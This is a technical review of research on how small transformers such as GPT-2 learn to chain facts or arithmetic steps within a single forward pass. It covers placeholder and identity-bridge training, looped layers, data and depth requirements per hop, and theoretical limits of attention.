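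The failure without in-distribution placeholder facts is the most informative, because the placeholder changes a fact's position but not the layer that looks it up. In "placeholder, Bo, rival", the name still enters at the bottom of the network. As with an ordinary atomic fact, the lower layers could find Dov and leave the upper layers nothing to look up.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that in-distribution facts connect the placeholder format to the two-hop examples. This could happen because the upper layers already combine what is at position 2 with the relation at position 3 to answer two-hop questions. They can do the same for "placeholder, Bo, landlord", since they hold a copy of that fact. It may then be easier for the model to treat every placeholder example this way, which would put a copy of the fact about Bo's rival in the upper layers too. But Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy,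 which doesn't show which layers retrieve Dov. Activation patching on the trained model could test this.

On the original graph, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the model had begun to generalise to out-of-distribution questions after the same number of training steps but had not reached full accuracy. Venuto and Venuto expect it would with more training but lacked the computing power to check. Leaving the in-distribution facts out of the placeholder format again prevented success. Including only some of the out-of-distribution facts, which had given partial success on the small graph, gave none here, although this too might change with more training.

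Each entity in the larger graph has only 20 of the 200 relations, so a given relation applies to about a tenth of the entities instead of all of them. The complete repair has therefore been demonstrated only on a small, dense graph. Even so, it shows that a transformer of this size can chain facts it never had to combine in training, without any change to its architecture.

### The identity bridge

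Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, propose an even smaller change to the data. They argue that nothing in the standard training set forces a model to treat Bo as an answer and Bo as an input as the same entity. They tested this by replacing "Bo" in "Bo, landlord" with the hidden state that a GPT-2 model produced after the equivalent of "Ada, mentor", and the model could not identify the landlord.

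One remedy is a zero-hop task called the identity bridge, in which the model has to repeat its input, such as outputting "Bo" when given "Bo". The training data contained these examples and the atomic facts, but no two-hop examples. In the simplest version, with one relation for each hop, models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered almost all two-hop questions correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine, and the standard GPT-2 model's accuracy fell too.

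Lin and colleagues don't think that this success comes from two lookups. They analyse a one-layer model that cannot perform lookups in sequence. It has a table $W$ of scores, with a row for each input token and a column for each possible answer, and it simply adds up the rows for the tokens in the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{x \in \text{question}} W_{x,y}.$$

For "Ada, mentor, landlord", the row for "mentor" raises the scores of all bridge entities and the row for "landlord" raises those of all final answers. Neither singles out Cyd. The model can be right only if Ada's own row favours Cyd, although no training example mentions them together. Lin and colleagues explain how this preference arises:

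1. The fact that Ada's mentor is Bo makes Ada's row favour Bo.
2. The fact that Bo's landlord is Cyd makes Bo's row favour Cyd.
3. The identity example makes Bo's row favour Bo as well, so it now overlaps with Ada's.
4. Training favours tables with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to mean fewer independent patterns. Reusing Bo's pattern for Ada is cheaper than storing a separate one, so Ada's row comes to favour Cyd.

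They prove that with one relation per hop, and under a technical assumption, the correct answer scores highest on every two-hop question if training includes the identity examples and there are enough entities. Without those examples, it does not. In this model, training builds a direct shortcut from Ada to Cyd, and the forward pass never uses Bo. The shortcut works when Ada has only one possible answer but is much less useful when she has many, because the model then also needs the relations to choose among them.

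GPT-2 produced a similar pattern of scores and, like the one-layer model, became less accurate as relations were added. Lin and colleagues conclude that it uses the same shortcut. The evidence is suggestive, but two models using different methods could both get worse on a harder task. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. In those models, the hidden state after "Ada, mentor" also moved closer to the one for "Bo". This looks more like chaining, although the plot covers only six examples per setting.

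A test for the same link in larger pretrained models leaves the first relation out of a question. For example, a prompt asks in which city a novel was born, without mentioning its author. After fine-tuning on single facts, models that answered the full two-hop question correctly also tended to answer the shortened one with the author's birthplace. But a person would probably also take the shortened question to be about the author. A model that identifies the author internally would give the same answer as one with a direct link from novel to city, so this test can't distinguish the two.

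Venuto and Venuto added identity examples to their 200-entity graph, again without two-hop examples, and accuracy stayed at zero on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions. They describe this as an adaptation of Lin and colleagues' experiment, not an exact replication. Lin and colleagues used a single second-hop relation and at most nine first-hop relations, so each subject had at most nine two-hop questions. In the 200-entity graph, 20 relations can occur at either hop, so each subject has 400 two-hop questions. The failure would be expected if the identity bridge works through direct links. It does not show whether identity examples would help a model that also trains on two-hop examples.

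It also makes direct links a less likely explanation for the placeholder result. In the same graph, neither identity examples nor placeholder examples produced any two-hop ability from atomic facts alone. The placeholder worked only when the model also had two-hop examples to learn from.

### Using the same layers twice

Another remedy is to change the architecture so that the model needs only one copy of each fact. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers more than once:

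$$h^{(k+1)} = f_\theta\big(h^{(k)}\big),$$

where $h^{(k)}$ is the set of hidden states after $k$ runs and the weights $\theta$ are the same each time. Suppose the fact about Bo's rival is in layer 3 of a four-layer block, and the model identifies Ada's mentor as Bo only at layer 4. On the second run, layer 3 can use Bo's identity to look up his rival. The fact has to be learned only once, and an atomic example is enough to teach it. Continuous thoughts also send a hidden state through the same layers again, but as a new position in the sequence.

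This works only if the vector for Bo at the end of the first run resembles the one the block receives when "Bo" is a word in the input. Otherwise the fact is stored in layer 3, but the vector does not retrieve it.

Wang and colleagues tested a shared-weight version of their 8-layer model, in which the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four. On the 2,000-entity graph, at a ratio of 12.6, it learned to answer questions that combine two out-of-distribution facts, though much more slowly than in-distribution questions. Zhang and colleagues shared the layers in the same way, and also tried a Llama-style architecture and English sentences built from Wikidata.

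| Model and data | Only the first hop out-of-distribution | Only the second hop out-of-distribution | Both hops out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, English | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, English | 98% | 74% | 62% |

These are large gains over the standard model when the second hop is out-of-distribution, but their exact size is uncertain, because in an appendix to the same paper the shared-weight model scores 80% with an out-of-distribution first hop and 60% with two out-of-distribution facts. The figures may come from models of different depth. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 4 to 24 layers, and the 4-layer model reached only about 10% with two out-of-distribution facts, while deeper models did better.

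They also checked whether the bridge entity returns to the form of an input by comparing the layer-5 vector that represents Bo after "Ada, mentor" with the layer-1 vector for the word "Bo". The cosine similarity was about zero in the standard model and 0.81 with shared weights. The shared layers therefore receive the bridge entity in nearly the same form both times, as the explanation requires. Shared weights don't guarantee this for facts learned after the main training, and the models of He and colleagues could not use such facts as second hops.

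The looped model in *DiscoLoop* (2026) feeds back a token embedding along with the hidden state. The second pass through the layers therefore receives the bridge entity as a cleaner signal, in a form the layers already process in ordinary input. On symbolic two-hop questions, the model generalised sooner than an ordinary looped model and reached higher final accuracy.

The researchers also examine the model's prediction after the first run. If that prediction is already correct for a two-hop training example, the model has probably memorised the answer and isn't using the second run for the second hop. They report that looping discourages this memorisation and that the added embedding discourages it further.

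Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, also trained models from scratch and found that looped transformers could combine facts in new ways where ordinary transformers struggled. Running more loops at test time let the looped models answer questions with more hops than any in training. This is some evidence of step-by-step chaining, because a memorised answer or a direct link from subject to answer should not need extra loops. However, too many loops make predictions worse, a problem Kohli and colleagues call overthinking, which prevents the models from following very long chains.

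### Facts written as answers to say

The models so far were trained from scratch. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) studies adding new facts to pretrained models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, fine-tuning teaches the model that gelato was created in Portugal, but it still answers "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated.

The model learned the second fact, that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, in pretraining, so this failure is probably not due to the upper layers lacking a copy of that fact. Shi argues that fine-tuning trains the model to output "Portugal" at the end of the forward pass, but the second hop reads the country from the hidden state at the end of the description, starting in the middle layers. At layer 24 of 28, this state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 23% of questions before fine-tuning and 38%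 afterwards.

Shi tested this account by replacing that state with the one the original model produces for "Portugal" in the neutral sentence "This is about Portugal". In models trained with various existing methods, this raised two-hop accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%. The memory-injection experiments on GPT-2 did not include this comparison with another named entity.

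Shi's training method, called LEGIBLE, aims to produce the right state directly. It adds two terms to the usual language-modelling loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the state at layer $t$ after a description $d$, such as "the country of origin of gelato". The state $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state at that layer when it reads the new entity $o$, in this case Portugal, in the neutral sentence. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ penalises changes to the states for other subjects, such as the country of origin of another food, and $w$ sets the strength of both terms. The method uses no two-hop training examples.

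The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 213 questions in which the first hop uses a new fact and the second uses a fact the model had already learned. CaKE is an earlier method that fine-tunes on practice questions written by another language model. Strict scoring rejects outputs that name the bridge entity or the old answer.

| Model | Two-hop accuracy | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54% | 35% |
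| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 15% |
| CaKE | 27% | 14% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 50% |

After LEGIBLE, the model combined new facts with old ones more often than it had combined the original facts with each other. Ordinary fine-tuning still had the problem in a larger model, reaching only 38% at 14 billion parameters. On questions from Balesni and colleagues that link invented people to real things, Qwen2.5-7B scored 11% with ordinary fine-tuning and 41% with LEGIBLE. The model scored 66% when the question named the real thing directly.

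An association between "Portugal" and "Lisbon" could explain some of these successes, but probably not most of them. The questions ask for capitals, languages, heads of state and other properties, so the model has to use the second relation to choose the right one. Shi also applied LEGIBLE to true facts the model already knew and tested them with second relations that never appeared in training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. In three models trained with LEGIBLE, putting the old entity's state back cut accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%, which shows that their answers depend on the bridge entity.

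LEGIBLE helps only with the facts it is applied to and doesn't teach the model a general skill of combining facts. When Shi rewrote 120 facts of one relation, accuracy on the relation's other facts rose only from 54% to 56%. Shi also looked for a general conversion by fitting a single matrix to turn the model's states after descriptions of authors into its states when reading their names. A matrix fitted on half of the authors did not help with the other half. In the partial placeholder result, success similarly depended on how many of the out-of-distribution facts the model had seen in the new format.

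### Which explanations survive

The lack of a second copy of the facts in the upper layers remains the best explanation for failures on the second hop. Zhang and colleagues added the facts to those layers, while looping the layers lets the model use one copy twice. Shi's tests of AlphaEdit, a method that writes new facts into early layers, suggest that pretrained models have the same weakness. With AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 58% of two-hop questions when only the first fact was new, but 9% when only the second was.

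The form of the bridge entity is a separate factor. Fine-tuned models can fail even when they already know the second fact, because the state at the end of the description does not represent the new entity. This also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues' upper-layer training helped so little on questions with two out-of-distribution facts.

The repairs count against the view that these models lack a general ability to reason, or that the ordinary transformer architecture rules out chaining. Venuto and Venuto changed only how the facts appeared in training, and Shi added no reasoning examples.

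Accuracy alone can't show that a repaired model makes two lookups. In the simplest identity-bridge task, models score almost perfectly on combinations they have never seen, but according to Lin and colleagues' own analysis, they probably skip the bridge entity. Training from scratch rules out memorised composites, but not links that the model builds between subject and answer during training.

The evidence for two-step inference is strongest for LEGIBLE, where changing the bridge entity's state changes the accuracy of the answer. It is also fairly strong for looped models, which convert the bridge entity back into the form of an input and can use extra loops for extra hops. For the placeholder method, the ablations make a direct link unlikely, but no one has tested whether the answer changes with the bridge entity. One could replace the state for Bo at position 2 with that of another entity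 and see whether the model names that entity's rival.

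## What each extra hop costs in data, depth and capacity

Nearly all the experiments so far stop at two hops. A small transformer that learns to chain two facts may also be able to chain three or four, but each extra hop could require more training data, more layers and more storage. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured the data and layer requirements by training GPT-2 small from scratch on two-, three- and four-hop questions.

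The researchers invented two sets of people, one with 250 people and 10 relations and the other with 500 people and 20 relations. They sorted each set into five equal tiers, and each relation links a person to a random person in the next tier. The training text states every fact in a sentence such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and adds questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Every question starts from someone in the bottom tier, so a chain of four hops always reaches an answer. They then tested the model on questions not in the training set.

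### How fast the questions multiply

Each hop adds a free choice among all the relations. With $|E|$ people, $|R|$ relations and $k$ hops, the number of possible questions is

$$Q_k = \frac{|E|}{5}\,|R|^k,$$

because a fifth of the people can start a chain. For the larger set, this gives 100 × 20² = 40,000 two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions, all built from the same 10,000 facts. Doubling the number of relations to 40 would double the number of facts but multiply the four-hop questions by 16, to 256 million.

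Yao and colleagues counted a task as learned when the model answered more than 80% of the new questions correctly. The table shows how many training questions this took.

| People and relations | Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest that succeeded | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 10 | 2 | 5,000 | none tested | 4,000 | 80% |
| 250 and 10 | 3 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
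| 250 and 10 | 4 | 500,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| 500 and 20 | 2 | 40,000 | none tested | 20,000 | 50% |
| 500 and 20 | 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 500 and 20 | 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. The increase is steep, about tenfold per hop in the larger set, but the exact rate is uncertain because they tried only three chain lengths and a smaller two-hop training set might also have worked. The requirement also grows more slowly than the number of possible questions, so the share of questions needed for training shrinks as hops are added.

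Neither a lack of practice with individual facts nor a missing second copy of a fact can explain the failures here. In the larger set, each hop draws on 2,000 facts, so 20,000 training questions use each fact about ten times at its hop, whether the questions have two hops or four. With that many questions, the model reached 99.9% accuracy on two hops but only 2.5% on three and 2.0% on four.

To find out why long chains need so much training data, the researchers restricted the first two hops of the four-hop questions to one relation each. The model then needed only 20,000 training questions instead of 2 million. They infer that the data requirement comes mainly from the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in the chain. The restriction leaves 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible questions, as many as in the two-hop task. But it may also shorten the chain. If the first two relations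 never change, each starting person leads to only one person two hops away, and the model can learn that pair as a single link. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the two causes.

GPT-2 medium and large, trained from scratch on the smaller set, needed the same training-set sizes as GPT-2 small. OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on the larger set, also needed 200,000 three-hop and 2 million four-hop questions. The researchers ran each of these variants only once.

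### One lookup after another

The model that learned four hops appears to chain the facts in order. In these questions the person's name comes after all the relations, so no earlier position can contain the bridge entities. Probes found all of them at the last position, just before the answer. The researchers then replaced the state at that position with one from a question that differed only in the entity at one hop. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones had an effect in deeper layers. This extends the two-stage route found in two-hop models to longer chains.

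Such a route needs enough layers. Yao and colleagues trained shallower models on the smaller set, with as much data as the 12-layer model had needed.

| Questions | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To pass 90% accuracy, the model needed one more layer than the number of hops. The researchers call this experiment preliminary, and shallower models might do better with more data or other training settings. The two-layer model also answered 25% of four-hop questions correctly, far above the 2% expected from guessing, although it has too few layers for four lookups in sequence. It may have memorised links across several hops.

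### Short chains first

Yao and colleagues reduced the data requirement by teaching shorter chains first. Their curriculum begins with two-hop questions, then adds three-hop and finally four-hop questions. For comparison, they trained another model on the same kinds of questions, mixed from the start, for the same total number of steps. No test question contained any of the shorter training questions as a part. The table shows how many questions of the target length the model needed in the larger set.

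| Training method | Three-hop questions needed | Four-hop questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target length only | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Mixed with shorter questions | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Curriculum | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The four-hop curriculum also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, which brought its total to 232,000. That is still about 12% of the 2 million questions the model needed without the curriculum. Mixing did help in the smaller set, where it halved the four-hop data requirement, but it helped less than the curriculum did.

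The order matters, probably because a model gets little benefit from learning one step of a long chain until the other steps work. Without a curriculum, the layers that handle the first three bridge entities all became important at about the same time, around training step 17,000. With a curriculum, the model learned the first lookup before it had to learn the second, and so on.

Looping the layers, one of the remedies for two-hop failures, also reduces how much training data a model needs. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the three-hop task with six layers that ran once, twice or four times. They varied the training set from 2.5% to 25% of the possible questions and found that models with more loops learned from fewer examples. They report that looped models often need far fewer examples than unlooped models with the same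 amount of computation, such as one with 24 separate layers. They suggest this is because a looped model has to find one procedure it can repeat, while a model with separate layers has to learn each step independently.

### Counting the bits behind a two-hop answer

If a model needs a copy of each fact for every hop, chaining facts should also take up more of its storage. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this by measuring how much information trained models had stored. The models used Meta's Llama design and had 250,000 to 15 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-2.

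The measure compares the information in the dataset with the model's remaining uncertainty. Naming one of 1,000 people at random takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. If the model gives the correct name a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored about 9. For a whole dataset containing $H_{\text{data}}$ bits of random facts, the stored information is at least

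$$C = H_{\text{data}} - \sum_{\text{facts}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(\text{correct answer})}.$$

Earlier work found that well-trained transformers store up to about 2 bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 bits in their single-hop experiments.

How much information a model stores for two-hop questions depends on how it finds the answer. The researchers gave each invented person 17 relations to other people. The table shows the storage for 1,000 people, excluding their names and other properties.

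| Method | Answers to store | Bits | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both hops | 17,000 | 169,000 | 85,000 |
| Two copies of each fact | 34,000 | 339,000 | 169,000 |
| Every two-hop answer memorised | 289,000 | 2,880,000 | 1,440,000 |

The researchers calculated how many bits their models would have stored under each method and compared the results with the limit of 2 bits per parameter. Two copies of the facts fitted best for models that answered directly, while the results for models that wrote out the bridge entity first were consistent with one copy. These models need only one because the written name re-enters the model at the first layer.

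The fit is loose, since the smallest models for each dataset stored far less than 2 bits per parameter. The calculation also tests two assumptions at once, the storage limit and the method. But Johnston and colleagues have independent evidence from removing parts of the two-hop training data. Without chain of thought, their models could answer a new question only if each fact had appeared at the same hop in another training question. Two separate copies of the facts would produce this pattern. Ye and colleagues found that a model with more layers and far more parameters could learn to handle a new first hop, but only late in training.

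Chain of thought did not remove every failure. Models that wrote out the bridge entity could always use a fact they had never practised as a second hop, but they failed when a question started with a person who had never started a two-hop question in training. Storing facts efficiently therefore did not guarantee that a model could apply them in every question.

Linear probes could not distinguish the models that chained facts from those that memorised answers, even though the two kinds differed in storage and generalisation.

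### When a small model gets trapped

Johnston and colleagues also made some very small models memorise composite answers permanently by reducing the number of relations from 17 to 4. They kept four other properties, such as birth city, so each person had 8 single-hop questions and 32 two-hop questions. Training still included ten two-hop examples for every single-hop one, so each two-hop question appeared 2.5 times as often as each single-hop question, compared with about 0.6 times as often with 17 relations.

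A model in this position gains more at first by memorising two-hop answers than by learning facts, so it memorises answers until its storage is full. To start chaining, it would have to give up memorised answers to make room for the facts, and its error would rise for a while. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so the model keeps the memorised answers. These models learned little about the single facts and could not answer any of the held-out types of two-hop question. Chaining would have required only half the storage, because it needs two copies of 8 facts per person, or 16 answers, instead of 32.

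Spare capacity may explain why the model that Wang and colleagues trained moved beyond memorisation. At 2 bits per parameter, its nearly 60 million parameters could hold about 120 million bits. Memorising all its atomic facts and two-hop training examples takes only about 3.4 million bits, so the model could keep the memorised answers while it learned the two-stage route.

### What one attention layer cannot do

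Some researchers have looked for the cause of multi-hop failures in the transformer design itself. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer can't reliably compose two large functions. In this setting, the prompt contains all the facts. It lists everyone's mother, then every mother's profession, and the model must give the profession of John's mother.

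In the proof, three imaginary people share the layer's work. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier has the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message, but they can't talk to each other.

1. Suppose Grace tells Xavier for free that John's mother is Helen. He still needs Helen's profession, which only Faye knows.
2. Faye doesn't know that he needs Helen's entry, so her message has to work for any mother. With $n$ mothers and $n$ possible professions, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and it takes $n \log_2 n$ bits to identify the right one.
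3. If she sends fewer bits, at least two different lists produce the same message. Xavier can't tell them apart, so he gets some questions wrong.
4. In an attention layer, Faye's message consists of her share of each head's weighted sum. With $H$ heads that each output $d$ numbers at a precision of $p$ bits, plus one number per head for the total weight, it contains $H(d+1)p$ bits.

The layer must therefore make errors whenever

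$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, each with an output of 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the left side is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, so the theorem applies only when there are more than about 1,220 mothers. A prompt with that many facts would exceed GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens. Even for very large $n$, the theorem never guarantees an error rate above one third.

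Peng and colleagues point out that the first function hardly matters, because Grace reveals its value. The same argument applies to a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last word. The proof therefore shows how little one layer can gather before the item to look up is identified, and isn't specific to chaining. A second layer removes the obstacle, since the first can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result no longer holds for multiple layers. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) restates the one-layer limit as a requirement that the embedding dimension grow as a power of the input length.

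Yao and colleagues prove a bound for deeper models with a similar argument. If the name comes last, everything before it is independent of the name, and the final positions can receive only a limited number of bits about the relations. For some sets of relations, a model with $L$ layers and width $d$ then needs

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

They assume that the name doesn't affect where the heads attend. The bound grows linearly with the number of hops, but its constant is tiny. For GPT-2 small at 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The bound can't explain why their models needed five layers for four hops.

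*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each layer as a round of communication and proves a bound without that assumption about attention. Yao and colleagues note, however, that the bound is for a harder task in which every function takes an additional input, so it doesn't cover ordinary multi-hop questions.

### Storing the answers in the embeddings

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) considers facts stored in the model itself, which is closer to the GPT-2 experiments. It shows that a model can keep facts in its embeddings instead of its MLP layers. Ada's vector would combine information about her mentor, her neighbour and all her other relations, and a small MLP would select the part needed to answer the question.

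For $N$ entities, $R$ relations and $k$ hops, they construct three networks that answer every question correctly. The table shows how each network's size grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each fact in the MLPs | $k$ | $k + \log N + \log R$ | $NR$ |
| Store all $k$-hop answers in the embeddings | $k$ | $R^k \log N + k$ | $R^k \log N$ |
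| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | $R \log N + k$ | $R \log N$ |

With 1,000 entities and 10 relations, $\log_2 N$ is about 10. The MLP method needs a width on the order of 10,000 for any number of hops. The embedding method avoids repeated lookups in the MLPs by storing composite answers in advance, such as the landlord of Ada's mentor. It needs a dimension of about 1,000 for two hops, 10,000 for three and 100,000 for four. With chain of thought, the embeddings only have to store single-hop answers, because once the model has written "Bo", it reads Bo's embedding, which contains his landlord.

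Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound for models that don't write out their steps. If $D$ is the number of bits in one embedding, the attention and MLP weights together must contain at least

$$\max\Big\{(R-1)N\log_2\tfrac{N}{e} - ND,\;\; m\big[R^k(\log_2 N - 1) - D\big]\Big\} - RD$$

bits, where $m = \lfloor N / (2R^{2k}) \rfloor$. Small embeddings force the weights to hold most of the facts, while large enough embeddings remove the requirement. At GPT-2's size it usually disappears. With 16-bit numbers, one embedding in GPT-2 small has 12,288 bits. For 500 entities and 20 relations, the first term is about 71,000 bits minus 6.1 million, and $m$ is zero, so the theorem requires nothing of the weights.

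Their multi-hop experiment used one layer, 2,048 entities and an embedding dimension of 256. With chain of thought and trainable embeddings, the model was nearly perfect even with four hops and 16 relations. Without chain of thought, accuracy dropped sharply as hops and relations increased. This shows that writing out steps helps, but it doesn't test what extra layers could do, since both constructions without chain of thought use one layer per hop.

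### What a network can express and what it learns

None of these theorems rules out two-hop reasoning in GPT-2, even in its 12-layer version. A network can express a computation if some setting of its weights performs it, but training may not find that setting. The experiments suggest that this is usually why small models fail.

The same 12-layer network scores 4.9% on three-hop questions after training on 100,000 of them and 100% after training on 400,000. This is the clearest evidence that the difficulty lies in learning the solution, since the unchanged architecture could always express it. The curriculum also changes only the data and their order. A model with 24 separate layers could compute exactly what a six-layer block looped four times computes, by repeating that block's weights in each group of six layers. If it needs more examples than the looped model, that difference must also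 lie in learning.

Storage isn't the obstacle in these experiments either. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small could hold around 250 million bits, while the 10,000 facts in Yao and colleagues' larger set take less than 100,000. Even a separate copy for every hop would use only a tiny fraction of that capacity. Pretrained GPT-2 also has to store what it learns from web text, so a second copy of a rarely mentioned fact may take up capacity that would be more useful for other information.

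Depth could still limit pretrained models. Yao and colleagues gave every person a single-token name, and their model was using the first bridge entity by layer 1. In natural text, a model first has to combine the words of a description such as "the largest coral reef system in the world". In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 9 on average, even when the model answered correctly. Layers in different models aren't directly comparable, but if GPT-2 small needed as many layers, it would have only three left for the second hop.

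## GPT-2 trained on chained arithmetic

A chained calculation is a multi-hop problem in which each hop is an addition or a subtraction. The prompt supplies every number, so a model can't fail for lack of a stored fact about some person or place. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as

$$a = 6 + 2,\quad b = a - 3,\quad c = 4 + b,\quad c = \,?$$

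The first step combines two numbers, and each later step combines the previous result with a new number. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 23 counts as 0 and −1 counts as 22. Every number is then a single token, and a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

The model has GPT-2's 12 layers, but the researchers replaced its position vectors with rotary embeddings to help it handle problems longer than those in training. They trained it on problems with one to five steps. The training set contains every possible one-step calculation and 25,000 templates for each longer length, each written with two sets of variable names. When each template had only one set of names, the model struggled even with templates it had seen in training if the variable names were new.

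A model could also do well by memorising partial results. If the training set contains "f=1+2, s=3−f", a test problem that begins with the same two calculations needs one fewer step. The researchers removed such problems from the test set, even if their variables had different letters.

### Equations in order

When every problem listed its equations in the order of calculation, the model correctly answered 100% of new problems with up to five steps. It also correctly answered 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had not trained on either length.

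Lin, Xie and colleagues used activation patching to find out how. They inserted states from a run with the first number changed and measured the effect on the score of the correct answer $r$:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{\text{Logit}_{\text{clean}}(r) - \text{Logit}_{\text{patched}}(r)}{\text{Logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)}.$$

Replacing a single state made little difference, so they replaced blocks of two neighbouring positions in two neighbouring layers. The effect was strongest at the end of each equation and moved into deeper layers from one equation to the next. One would expect this if the model finishes a step at the end of its equation and later layers use the result in the next step.

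A second experiment tested whether the model passes on only an intermediate result or also the numbers used to compute it. In "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", the value of d is 15. Changing the start to "a=4+1, d=a+10" alters two numbers but leaves d at 15, while "a=4+1, d=a+4" makes it 9. If the model passes on only the value of d, patching in states from the first variant should stop having an effect once the model has computed d. The patching effect faded from the third equation onward when d stayed the same and remained strong when d changed. The later states therefore carry the intermediate result and little about the numbers that produced it.

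The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself and the five tokens before it, the model could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered rapidly with larger windows. Each equation takes six tokens, so the end of the previous equation falls just outside the six-token window. This cuts the direct connection between the two places where patching found the results. In principle, a model could still relay information through the tokens in between over several layers, but the failure shows that this model had not learned to do so.

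Together, these tests are strong evidence that the model calculates the steps one after another in a single forward pass. Yao and colleagues found the same kind of step-by-step computation in GPT-2 models that chained facts about invented people.

### Equations in mixed order

Lin, Xie and colleagues then trained the model on problems with the equations shuffled, such as "c=4+b, a=6+2, b=a−3". The model had to use the variable names to determine which equation to solve first. The training set included up to five orderings of each template, about 850,000 examples in total.

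The table shows the percentage of test problems this model answered correctly. The last column gives the expected share of problems in which no equation subtracts a variable from a number, as "b=3−a" does. Each equation after the first has a one-in-four chance of taking that form, so the share is $0.75^{k-1}$ for $k$ steps.

| Steps | Forward order | Reverse order | Random order | Expected share with no subtracted variable |
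|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 81% | 83% | 56% |
| 4 | 57% | 51% | 53% | 42% |
| 5 | 43% | 38% | 37% | 32% |
| 6 | 23% | 19% | 23% | 24% |

As problems get longer, accuracy approaches the share of problems in which no variable is subtracted. The researchers confirmed the connection by sorting problems by the number of subtracted variables.

| Problems | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
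|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, forward | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| Three steps, random | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| Four steps, forward | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| Four steps, random | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
| Five steps, forward | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Five steps, random | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

In five-step problems, the model usually failed when one variable was subtracted and did no better than guessing when two or more were. The model trained on ordered equations did not have this difficulty, and its accuracy varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, even in seven-step problems.

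### Chaining the numbers

Lin, Xie and colleagues explain the failure by the arithmetic shortcut of summing the signed numbers. For "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", the steps give a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9. Chaining the numbers gives the same answer:

$$6 + 2 - 3 + 4 = 9.$$

If the second equation is instead "b=3−a", the steps give b = 3 − 8 = −5 and c = 4 − 5 = −1, which is 22 modulo 23. A model that treats "3−a" like "a−3" still gets 9. If it instead counts the 3 as positive because no minus sign precedes it, it gets 15. Both answers are wrong because neither calculation reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2, as subtracting "a" requires.

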